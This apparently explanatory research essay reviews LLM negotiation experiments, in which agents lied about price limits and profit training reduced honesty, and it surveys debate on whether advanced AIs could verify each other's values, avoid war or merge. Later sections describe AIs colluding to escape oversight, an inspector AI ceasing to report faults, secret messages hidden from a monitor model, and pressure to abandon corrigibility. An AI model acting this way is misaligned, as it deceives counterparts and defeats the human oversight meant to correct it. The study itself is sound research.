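With every model, sellers did worst when they alone knew both limits and best when only the buyer did.

The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies when the parties cannot be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Here a trade was always worthwhile, because the buyer's possible price limits were all above the seller's. A price of $2.10 for the rice would have suited every possible buyer and seller.

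### Why knowing more did not help

The uninformed agents may have done better because they opened with more ambitious prices. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, so an equal split would be $2.10. Suppose also that each agent opens with the best price that, as far as it knows, the other might accept, and that they then meet halfway.

If only the seller knows both limits, it asks for $2.55, the most the buyer will pay. The buyer thinks the seller might accept as little as $1.20, so it offers that. Meeting halfway, at about $1.88, gives the seller only 25% of the gain. If both know the limits, they open at $2.55 and $1.65 and meet at $2.10. If neither does, they open at $3.00 and $1.20 and again meet at $2.10. Real negotiations are less tidy, but the two Claude models came fairly close to this pattern.

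In one negotiation over bottled water, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer knew the seller would accept as little as $3.03 but opened at $3.50. The seller, which did not know the buyer's limit of $4.88, opened at $4.75. They settled on $4.10, almost exactly halfway between their opening prices, which gave the seller 58% of the total gain from the trade.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues give a similar explanation in one part of their paper, where they write that the informed side concedes towards the other side's opening price. Elsewhere they write that the uninformed side concedes, but the prices support only the first explanation.

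The rules may also have made the informed agents' knowledge less useful. In theory, an agent that knows the other's limit can make a final offer just inside it and refuse to discuss anything else. That is harder when both sides name prices at the same time. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in a bargaining experiment where the agents took turns. In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it.

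When the seller made the offer, sellers based on all ten models gained more if only they knew both sides' price limits than if both sides knew only that some price would suit them both. When the buyer made the offer, sellers based on nine of the ten models did no better, or did worse, with that extra knowledge. So language models can exploit private information when the rules favor them, but the information alone often does not help.

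*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a more complicated deal. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, colour, delivery date and warranty. Each had its own utility function, and some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

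When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. The models' written reasoning showed that the informed agents understood the other side's priorities and often mentioned them early on. They then made offers closer to what the other side wanted, but did not reliably ask for something valuable in return. A good negotiator might concede the colour, which it barely cares about, to get a better price.

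The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on the agents' utility functions. Cosentino and colleagues also made the agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

An AI that revealed its values to one of these agents would therefore risk less than theory suggests. But that depends on the agent bargaining badly, and training can make it bargain better.

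### Do the lies pay?

Some of the false claims in the grocery experiment were blatant. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that should have accepted anything above $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". It later claimed it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price. The buyer's limit was $2.64, so the seller got 74% of the gain. In another negotiation, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully said its limit for some bananas was $1.20. It still sold them for $1.55 to a buyer who would have paid up to $2.00, so it got 44% of the gain.

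Two conversations cannot show whether lying gets an agent a better deal, and neither can the comparison between models. Each model bargained against itself, so its average share across both roles had to be about half, however honest it was. Finding out would require having less honest models bargain against more honest ones.

A false claim can also harm both sides. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost. Its private notes recorded that the offer would give it a profit of 2.6 but that it should push for more. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably a little above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected this too, so they missed a deal worth 3.6 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. Erdogan and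 colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the seller intended to deceive or that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour.

The honesty scores in the grocery experiment also need some caution, because the judge, GPT-5.2, was one of the five models tested and graded its own conversations. It rated itself, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B about equally, at roughly 1.36 overall, and rated the two Claude models lower, at 1.23 and 1.11. A judge from another company might have ranked them differently.

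Haggling also usually involves some bluffing. The experiment included no human bargainers for comparison, and an ordinary market trader might not have scored much higher than the models. But for verifying values, the low scores matter more than the comparison with humans, because an agent that believed these models' claims about their limits would often have been wrong.

### Training an agent for profit

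Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain better. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the possible gain, or zero if there was no deal. It did not depend on what the agent claimed. The researchers trained agents with two different algorithms and tested each against an untrained one.

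Training made both the buyer and the seller less honest, although nobody rewarded them for lying. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 0.45 of the possible gain and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72.

The more aggressive seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer, which had previously kept 63% of the possible gain, now lost money on average. The buyer could have avoided this by checking each price against its limit, so the seller had partly learned to exploit a careless opponent. The seller also pushed too hard, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points.

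It is less clear how much more the trained agents lied. In one example, an untrained seller and a trained one opened negotiations over the same bag of salt with nearly identical messages about wanting a fair deal. The untrained seller asked for $5.50, while the trained one asked for $7.00, which was above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge gave the trained seller an honesty score of 0, but the seller's opening message made no claim about its own limit. Some of the drop in honesty scores may therefore reflect tougher prices rather than more false statements.

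With one of the two algorithms, training the buyer also lowered the untrained seller's honesty by about 0.1 in some conditions. The change in the trained buyer was much larger, but part of it might also have come from the conversations going differently. Miceli-Barone and colleagues regard the other algorithm's results as cleaner evidence.

They also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices usually moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal, although the model could have learned to split the gain equally and agree quickly. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43.

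According to the paper's main text, this joint training reduced the two sides' total gain by up to 0.14 of the amount available. An appendix gives 0.14 for a different pairing, in which the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer, and 0.08 for the model playing against itself. The detailed figures support the appendix, since the untrained buyer lost 0.27 and the trained seller gained 0.13, a net loss of 0.14.

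The loss was real in both cases. This suggests that each developer could make its own agent more profitable by training it this way, but if all of them did so, their agents might trust each other less and miss more deals. However, the experiment tested only one small model, which could not reason step by step before answering, and only single negotiations, so the agents had no reputation to protect.

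### What happens when agents know the truth

Erdogan and colleagues approximated perfect value verification between two AIs by putting the true values in both agents' prompts. They compared the results with a condition in which each agent knew only how the other ranked its options.

In the trading game, two agents, A and B, exchange units of two resources, X and Y. Suppose A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 5 and each unit of Y at 95. B values each unit of X at 55 and each unit of Y at 45.

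| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three X for three Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Three X for one Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The even exchange creates the most value, but B would prefer to give up only one Y. If B knows only that A prefers Y to X, it cannot tell whether A would accept such a poor rate. If B knows A's exact values, it can calculate that A would still gain 80, which makes it easier for B to demand this deal even though it creates less total value.

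Across 90 such markets, exact values helped some models and hurt others. The table shows how much of the maximum total gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Knowing only the other's ranking | Knowing the other's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trades using only the rankings, so exact values could do little more than help them compete over how to divide the gains. In markets where B had more opportunities to gain at A's expense, GPT-6 Sol agents made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised their own gain while lowering the total. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and A's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had more room to improve, and exact values helped them find better trades.

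When the agents had ten resources to trade instead of two, rankings were no longer enough, and exact values improved the outcome for nine of the ten models. A merge between two AIs would involve far more than ten kinds of outcome, so this result is probably more relevant to it than the one from the two-resource game.

Some false claims were also easier to challenge when both agents knew the exact values. In one such trade, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised the agent's own share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on more even terms.

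The agents could also make up for some missing information by talking. Lengthening conversations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with no information about each other's values, but by only 2.8 points when they knew them exactly. Nobody could check what the agents told each other, but such talk can still be useful when both sides could gain a lot from a good trade, as they could here.

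In an auction, nine of the ten models achieved smaller total gains when agents knew everyone's exact values and costs than when they knew only how these ranked. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussing it. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the maximum total gain when they knew only the ranking, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7 agents dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%.

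The prices matched buyers and sellers almost ideally, but many pairs failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered. For example, a seller whose cost is 40 might ask for 80, while a buyer who values the item at 90 might offer 50. Each knows that the other could accept its price, but they miss the deal because they have no rule for choosing a price between 40 and 90. Two AIs that fully knew each other's utility functions would have the same difficulty if they had to choose the weights for merging them without a rule.

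Exact values were much more useful when they went to a mediator. In a smaller test with four models, the researchers asked a third copy of the same model to propose the trade with the largest total gain, which each agent could accept or reject. With exact values, the mediator achieved nearly the maximum total gain. When the agents bargained directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings than with exact values.

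This supports the idea of negotiating through a neutral program that does not pass on what it learns. But the researchers gave the mediator the agents' true values. If it had needed to ask the agents, they could have exaggerated.

### Deals that lose money

A high rate of agreement can hide serious mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer with private information about customer demand negotiated with a seller over order quantity and price. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after each offer.

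The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring any losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If delay reduces the gains, taking this long would lose between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how patient the parties are.

The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest models.

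Newer models can still try to accept deals that lose them money. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations when it had no information about its counterpart's value or cost. It did so in 5 of 90 when it was told that a profitable price existed, and never when it was given the exact figures. A safeguard blocked all 13 deals. In 11 of them, the model had recommended rejecting the offer in its explanation. For example, one buyer for whom an item was worth 41.4 calculated that paying 55 would lose it money and wrote "reject instead", but still tried to accept.

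An agent that inferred its counterpart's values from such a decision would wrongly conclude that the buyer valued the item at 55 or more. An agent that read the buyer's private explanation would learn the buyer's true values but could not use them to predict what the buyer did.

Observers also can't reliably infer an agent's preferences from how hard it bargains. When models negotiated with copies of themselves in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The models had the same kind of instructions and faced the same situations, so the differences came from their bargaining habits rather than from what they were told to want.

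The division depended most on how much patience the prompt assigned to each agent, which explained 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could attribute to their experimental settings. They point out that a company's agent need not be as patient or impatient as the company itself. A company that urgently needs supplies could deploy an agent that sincerely bargains as though it can wait. This resembles an AI that adopts new values before a negotiation so that it can report them honestly, except that the company can return to its real priorities as soon as the deal is done.

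### Spotting a saboteur

Agents that meet repeatedly can judge one another by their past conduct. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five agents that negotiated 20 different projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had the hidden goal of making every negotiation fail, but it had to act like an ordinary participant and give plausible reasons for its votes.

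After each negotiation, the agents gave one another trust scores from 0 to 1 and carried them into the next negotiation. The researchers focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, by the fifth negotiation, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method.

Trust scores alone did not produce significantly more agreements. In the second setting, which had more cooperative participants, Grok agents agreed 45.5% of the time without the scores and 35.5% to 45.0% of the time with them. When the researchers also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the agents agreed 58.0% to 68.5% of the time.

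To check whether the explanation helped only by improving the scores, the researchers gave agents the scores from the earlier negotiations and added only the explanation. Agreement was still between 61.5% and 66.0%. The earlier scores had already been good enough to identify whom to trust, but the agents had not acted on them.

In every negotiation, some deal would have satisfied all four honest agents, and the saboteur could not have blocked it alone. But two rejections were enough to block a deal, and an honest agent that held out for something better supplied the second. In one case, an agent trusted the proposer but rejected a deal worth 77 to it because it hoped for one worth 92.

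The explanation helped Gemini much less, even though Gemini's scores were at least as accurate when each model used its best method. Compared with having no trust scores, Gemini improved by at most 16 percentage points in the second setting and did not improve significantly in the main one.

The saboteur was also easier to identify than many dishonest bargainers would be, because it wanted all deals to fail and its votes revealed this over time. An agent that wants a deal but exaggerates its needs to get better terms would behave much like an honest agent with demanding values.

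These results also show why agreement rates are a poor measure of success. In a test without trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini without step-by-step reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of its negotiations. In 67.8% of those deals, at least one agent accepted terms that were worse for it than no deal.

### A market with real owners

Most of these experiments used fictional goods and values, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Their agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting them.

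Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one determined which goods people exchanged. In that version, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were substantial because the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

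The owners did not seem to notice. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If people cannot tell that their own agent bargained badly, they will also find it hard to tell whether the other side's agent misled it.

Liang and Xu found that the more capable of two models from the same company tended to get better terms, but this did not hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

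Anthropic's trial also showed how hard it is to pass on preferences even when nobody is trying to hide them. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. It had guessed his taste correctly but not how much he would value a second one. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog, falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new home. This was not an attempt to get a better deal, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online.

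The participants were volunteers from one company, and they had reason to be considerate because they would meet to exchange the goods. Some told their agents to be nice, and others told them to bargain hard. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these sellers had set. The trial compared prices and satisfaction but did not test the agents' honesty, so it cannot show whether false claims would be as common in a real market as they were in the laboratory experiments.

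### What a price in a prompt can show

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers wrote each agent's values into its prompt as numbers, so they could detect with certainty any false claim about those values. Nobody could do that for a language model's own values, which may be inconsistent or which even the model may be unable to identify.

The experiments therefore show that language models will mislead a counterpart about a number when instructed to bargain for themselves or for somebody else, but not that the same models would lie about their own values. The prompts often encouraged the agents to treat the conversation as a contest. For example, Erdogan and colleagues told their agents that the only objective was to get as much utility as possible and that nobody would verify their statements. A model might regard bluffing in such a game as acceptable but still answer honestly if another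 AI asked about its real goals.

An agent with values of its own might also bargain more carefully. The Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it lost nothing it demonstrably cared about. An AI with something it valued at stake might avoid such a mistake and concede less readily than the informed agents did. But this is uncertain, since Zhou and Ackerman found that language models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Careless bargaining may come from a lack of skill, which stronger motives would not fix.

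A price limit is also much simpler than a utility function. The grocery agents had one number to hide, and they knew exactly what it was. An AI negotiating a merge would have to describe how much it values a vast range of outcomes, and it might get many of those values wrong by accident. Its counterpart would then have to distinguish these mistakes from lies.

None of these agents could prove what it valued, so an honest seller's stated limit looked just like a bluff. The experiments therefore cannot show whether language models would disclose their values if they could prove them, or whether they would treat another agent's silence as a bad sign.

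The Qwen model trained for profit comes closest to an agent with its own goal, because training changed its weights rather than just giving it an instruction. It pursued profit more aggressively even in conditions unlike those in its training. But its price limit still came from the prompt, so the training taught it how to bargain without giving it a lasting preference for one good over another.

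## Would more capable AIs find verification easier?

Today's language models cannot prove what they value, and they often bargain too carelessly for anyone to infer their values from their behaviour. More capable AIs would be better at inspecting each other but also at hiding things, so people who have studied the problem disagree about whether verification will become easier.

### The case for easy coordination

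Wei Dai expects advanced AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do, for example by combining their utility functions. His other argument doesn't depend on combining them. AI developers, or competition between AIs, can search a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds should be far better than people at working together, and developers would want to find them because good coordination is a competitive advantage.

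Dai therefore disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for making present institutions, such as laws, more likely to survive into the age of AI. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve those laws.

Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. One answer to the forum question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* is that intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want and will be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. This assumes that intelligence can remove those obstacles. Another contributor notes that if AI advances very quickly, the leading AIs may all be closely related to a single system.

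A commenter on Dai's post noted that farmers could organise on a scale that baffled hunter-gatherers, and that European powers divided up other continents while fighting one another. The commenter added that none of these groups achieved peace among themselves. The examples therefore suggest that AIs could cooperate against a weaker group, but not that they could fully trust each other.

Coordination may also improve gradually. In another forum exchange, one participant argued that people would then see AIs' power becoming more concentrated and would have time to respond. Another replied that advanced AIs could still end up acting as a single agent, even if they got there slowly.

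### Would competition favour readable minds?

Dai's suggestion that AIs with separable values could merge and outcompete the rest depends on how much output an AI loses by being readable. Suppose it loses 10% by keeping its values separate, and merging with another readable AI raises output by 20%. A readable AI that merges then produces 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as an unreadable one. But the first readable AI has nobody to merge with, so it produces only 0.9 times as much. If each AI meets one potential partner at random, being readable is an advantage only when more than about 56% of potential partners are readable too. Developers could pass this threshold by agreeing to build readable AIs, but competition alone might never produce enough of them.

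A critic also objected that, in evolution, cooperative animals do not always win, because an animal that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing does even better. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure it is mutual. For two merging AIs, that mechanism would have to include verification. Competition would therefore favour readable AIs only if others could already distinguish them from AIs that display false values.

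Dai accepts that developers might sacrifice coordination for other goals. They might train AIs to be bad at coordinating so that the AIs could not conspire against them. If competition did favour readable values, it might favour simple ones, because an AI that wants only paperclips could state its goal more easily than one with values as complicated as a person's.

### Copies and unfamiliar minds

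Critics have also argued that AIs might find coordination harder than people do, because a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world could break an agreement and escape punishment. A person has a body, which makes it harder to hide from the authorities.

Copying also undermines reputation, which works only if agents have persistent identities, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every agent a unique identifier. A could then tell which agent it was dealing with, but not what that agent wanted.

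Even copies of one AI may have different goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete. The paper predicts that AIs in this position will hedge as people do, for example by giving each other narrow permissions that expire.

AIs could also vary much more than people in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows a mild form of this problem. Three leading language models played six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each model made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. This produced gaps in their payoffs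 from the first round, which did not close by the tenth.

Agents can also mistrust each other when they have the same preference. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents acted for two employees who both wanted to avoid the same task. In their private reasoning, some agents doubted each other's stated motives. In 31 of 180 cases an agent offered the other a favour, such as a review, but the other agent cited an offer among its reasons for taking the unwanted task in only one run.

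These experiments used current models, so they cannot show whether the problem would persist in more capable ones. The problem might be smaller between AIs from the same developer, because they could resemble each other more closely than any two people do.

### Would advanced agents go to war?

One forum participant argued that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their values to each other, because any source code could be fake and they would be better at faking it. The participant concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, but admitted that this was too strong. They made an exception for two copies of the same code, though even these might cheat.

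Another participant replied that war wastes resources. If both agents could agree on each side's chance of winning, they could divide the resources in that proportion without fighting. The participant argued that agents might not know today how to arrange such a trade, but superintelligent ones would find a way.

The political scientist James Fearon had examined this argument for human states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two states that are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let A's chance of winning be *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c_A* and *c_B*. If both are neutral towards risk, they both prefer peace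 whenever A's share is between

*p − c_A* and *p + c_B*.

Since war always costs something, this range always exists. Fearon concluded that rational states fight for essentially two reasons:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them. If both were certain of winning the $100, each would expect $80 from war, and no split could satisfy them.
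- **Inability to commit.** The states can find a split that both prefer to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break the agreement.

Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually add payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

A forum example shows why drawing lots requires commitment. Suppose A has a 90% chance of beating B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A could not be held to the result, it would attack anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of defeat would then rise from 90% to 99%, so B would have no reason to agree to the roll.

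Dai thinks enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle for people than bargaining. A large company, for instance, cannot enforce a deal in which everyone stops shirking. If the same is true of AIs, they could gain a lot from verifying each other's actions, even without learning to verify values.

Private information would remain a problem. The optimist in the debate about war suggested a remedy similar to conditional disclosure. When A claims a secret military advantage, B can commit to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim. But A warns B just by mentioning the advantage, and the secret might itself be a way to cheat on commitments. B might also have to reveal its own secrets to prove that its promise is binding. Another participant suspected that agents with too little information to avoid war might also have too little to agree on such a procedure.

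Greater intelligence does not obviously help with this. Hammond and colleagues point out that bargaining under uncertainty fails because of the agents' incentives, not a lack of ability. An agent that demands more gets a better deal if the other agent accepts, but may lose the deal if the other refuses. A more intelligent agent would calculate this risk better but might still choose to take it.

### Conflicts that proof cannot prevent

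AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined a similar claim in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk about preventing conflict between AIs. They call a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome.

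They add miscoordination to Fearon's two causes and also consider agents whose preferences make them prone to conflict. They believe this list covers every cause of conflict between rational agents.

| Cause | Example | Could disclosure and commitment be enough to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each side is sure it would win | Yes |
| Inability to commit | A loses the die roll and attacks anyway | Yes |
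| Miscoordination | Each side commits to taking 60% | No |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Each side wants the other to suffer | No |

Two AIs can fail to coordinate even if they know everything about each other's values, because several deals may be reasonable and each AI may insist on a different one. The language models in the auction described earlier had similar trouble when they knew everyone's exact values.

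Spite can make war attractive to both sides. In Fearon's example, suppose each state subtracts *s* from its utility for every dollar the other gets. An even split is then worth 50(1 − *s*) to each, and war is worth 30(1 − *s*). Both states prefer the even split if *s* is below 1 and war if it is above 1. In the second case, no other split would make both prefer peace, so value verification would only confirm that they had no deal to reach. A taste for risk can have the same effect, since Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling.

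### Why the ability to verify might come too late

Clifton and his colleagues accept that very capable AIs might be much better than people at proving what they know and making binding promises, but in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* they describe two barriers that might still prevent such AIs from avoiding war.

One barrier is that early strategic pressure could make tools for cooperation risky to adopt. If several AIs are gaining power quickly, one that pauses to make itself readable might fall behind its rivals or expose a weakness. This pressure might ease later, but early decisions can last. Clifton and colleagues warn that AIs might become locked into designs that cannot solve information and commitment problems.

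This early period would be especially dangerous if AIs became able to fight before they could inspect each other. That is plausible because an attacker needs only one working method, while an inspector has to rule out every hidden goal or backdoor that matters.

The other barrier is that credible commitment and disclosure may require too much computation. As AIs become more capable, they may also become more complicated to inspect. Suppose A has to check how every pair of components in B interacts. Ten components form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If both AIs doubled in size and computing power, A would have twice the power to do about four times the work. Inspection won't necessarily get harder, though, because A might find a shortcut or B might build a simpler successor.

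One participant in the debate about war cited Löb's theorem to suggest that an agent can be certain only about agents weaker than itself. They gave no proof, and two DUPOCs, the programs that search for proofs of cooperation, can predict each other even though they are equally powerful. But DUPOCs are very simple programs, and each predicts only a single action.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argues that people cannot safely leave the problem of failed bargaining to the AIs. He thinks developers are better placed to coordinate a solution than the more far-sighted agents that would succeed them. Developers could at least agree on common inspection formats before their AIs had secrets to protect from one another.

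### The balance between deceiving and detecting

Clifton and colleagues suggested that AIs might let their counterparts examine copies of them, and a reader asked how anyone could tell a true copy from a fake. A co-author replied that they had assumed AIs might solve such practical problems in ways people cannot anticipate. The co-author conceded that AIs might also find unexpected ways to deceive each other, and did not know whether verification or deception would have the advantage as agents became more intelligent.

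The inspector may have some advantages. An honest AI wants to pass inspection, so it can choose a simple design, answer questions and build its successor in the open. A dishonest AI has to imitate all of this without revealing its real goal. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, models that broke their word had usually stated the deception beforehand in their private plans, and did so more than 90% of the time in the conditions with the most deception. An inspector who could read those plans would have caught most of the lies in advance. But a more capable AI that expected an inspection might learn to keep such intentions out of its written plans.

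Other evidence suggests the deceiver has the advantage. The same model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deception in different games, so its record in one setting was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a secure hardware enclave can confirm that the right code is running, but not that the agent's reasoning is sound. If someone has hijacked the agent through text hidden in its input, the enclave will still run it.

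A good test can also become less useful, even if it stays equally accurate, because the rewards of passing attract more impostors. Suppose an inspection passes every honest AI and 5% of dishonest ones. If one candidate in ten is honest, about 69% of those that pass will be honest. If more impostors apply and only one candidate in a hundred is honest, that share falls to about 17%.

The gap in capability between two AIs may matter more than how capable each one is. If B is far more capable than A, it can probably examine A thoroughly while hiding whatever it wants from A. A would then do better to rely on a trusted inspector as capable as B, if it can find one, or on a deal that is safe whatever B wants.

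### When credible promises support threats

An agent that can make its promises believable can often make its threats believable too. Clifton and colleagues therefore warn that partial improvements in credibility could make matters worse, and Hammond and colleagues call commitment "dual-use" for the same reason.

They give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Suppose the data is worth 100 to the victim and the criminal demands 40. If the victim thinks there is a 30% chance of getting the data back, paying is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the victim refuses. If the criminal can raise that estimate to 90%, paying is worth 90 − 40 = 50, so the victim pays and the crime becomes profitable. The victim could deter the attack by credibly committing never to pay. The danger is greatest when only the attacker can make commitments.

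An AI that could prove its values but could not commit to resisting threats might be safer keeping its values private, because an attacker who had verified them would know what to threaten.

Commitments are also dangerous when they rest on a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is more believable if nobody can cancel it, but then nobody can correct a false alarm. Hammond and colleagues also mention an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues warn that similar pressures could encourage people to hand decisions to AIs, because a threat is less credible when a human can intervene.

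### Cooperation at other people's expense

AIs that can trust each other could also work together against people. Hammond and colleagues note that this would undermine safety methods that have one AI look for faults in another. If the two AIs could verify that they both wanted to escape oversight, the one inspecting the other might stop reporting what it found.

Some forms of collusion need much less than this. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The results strongly suggest that the algorithms learned to keep prices high. They could do so by observing and reacting to prices, without proving anything about their goals. The difficulty of verifying values would therefore not protect people from every kind of collusion.

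AIs might also be able to hide their discussions. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model tried to send another a secret message inside ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Success rates rose when the two models shared knowledge that the observer lacked. A channel like this could help AIs negotiate in secret, but it wouldn't let them verify each other's values, because a secret message about an AI's values would still be cheap talk.

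### Human control as an obstacle to merging

Dai's prediction creates a problem for people who want AIs to remain corrigible (open to human correction). If A is corrigible and B is not, B has reason to refuse a joint successor that A's developers could later change. But if the developers could not change the successor, they would lose control of the resources they had given A.

Dai concludes that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with others. Otherwise developers might feel pressure to give up human control so that their AIs could merge. This pressure depends on how well verification works. Keeping human control could become a serious handicap if merging becomes easy and profitable, but a corrigible AI loses little by being unable to merge if other AIs cannot verify each other well enough to do so.

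A's developers might be able to reduce the handicap by joining the negotiation and binding themselves to make only certain corrections. B would then have to check that they kept their promise. The developers are people, with no source code for B to inspect, so B would have to rely on contracts, shared control of the hardware or some other limit on what they could do.
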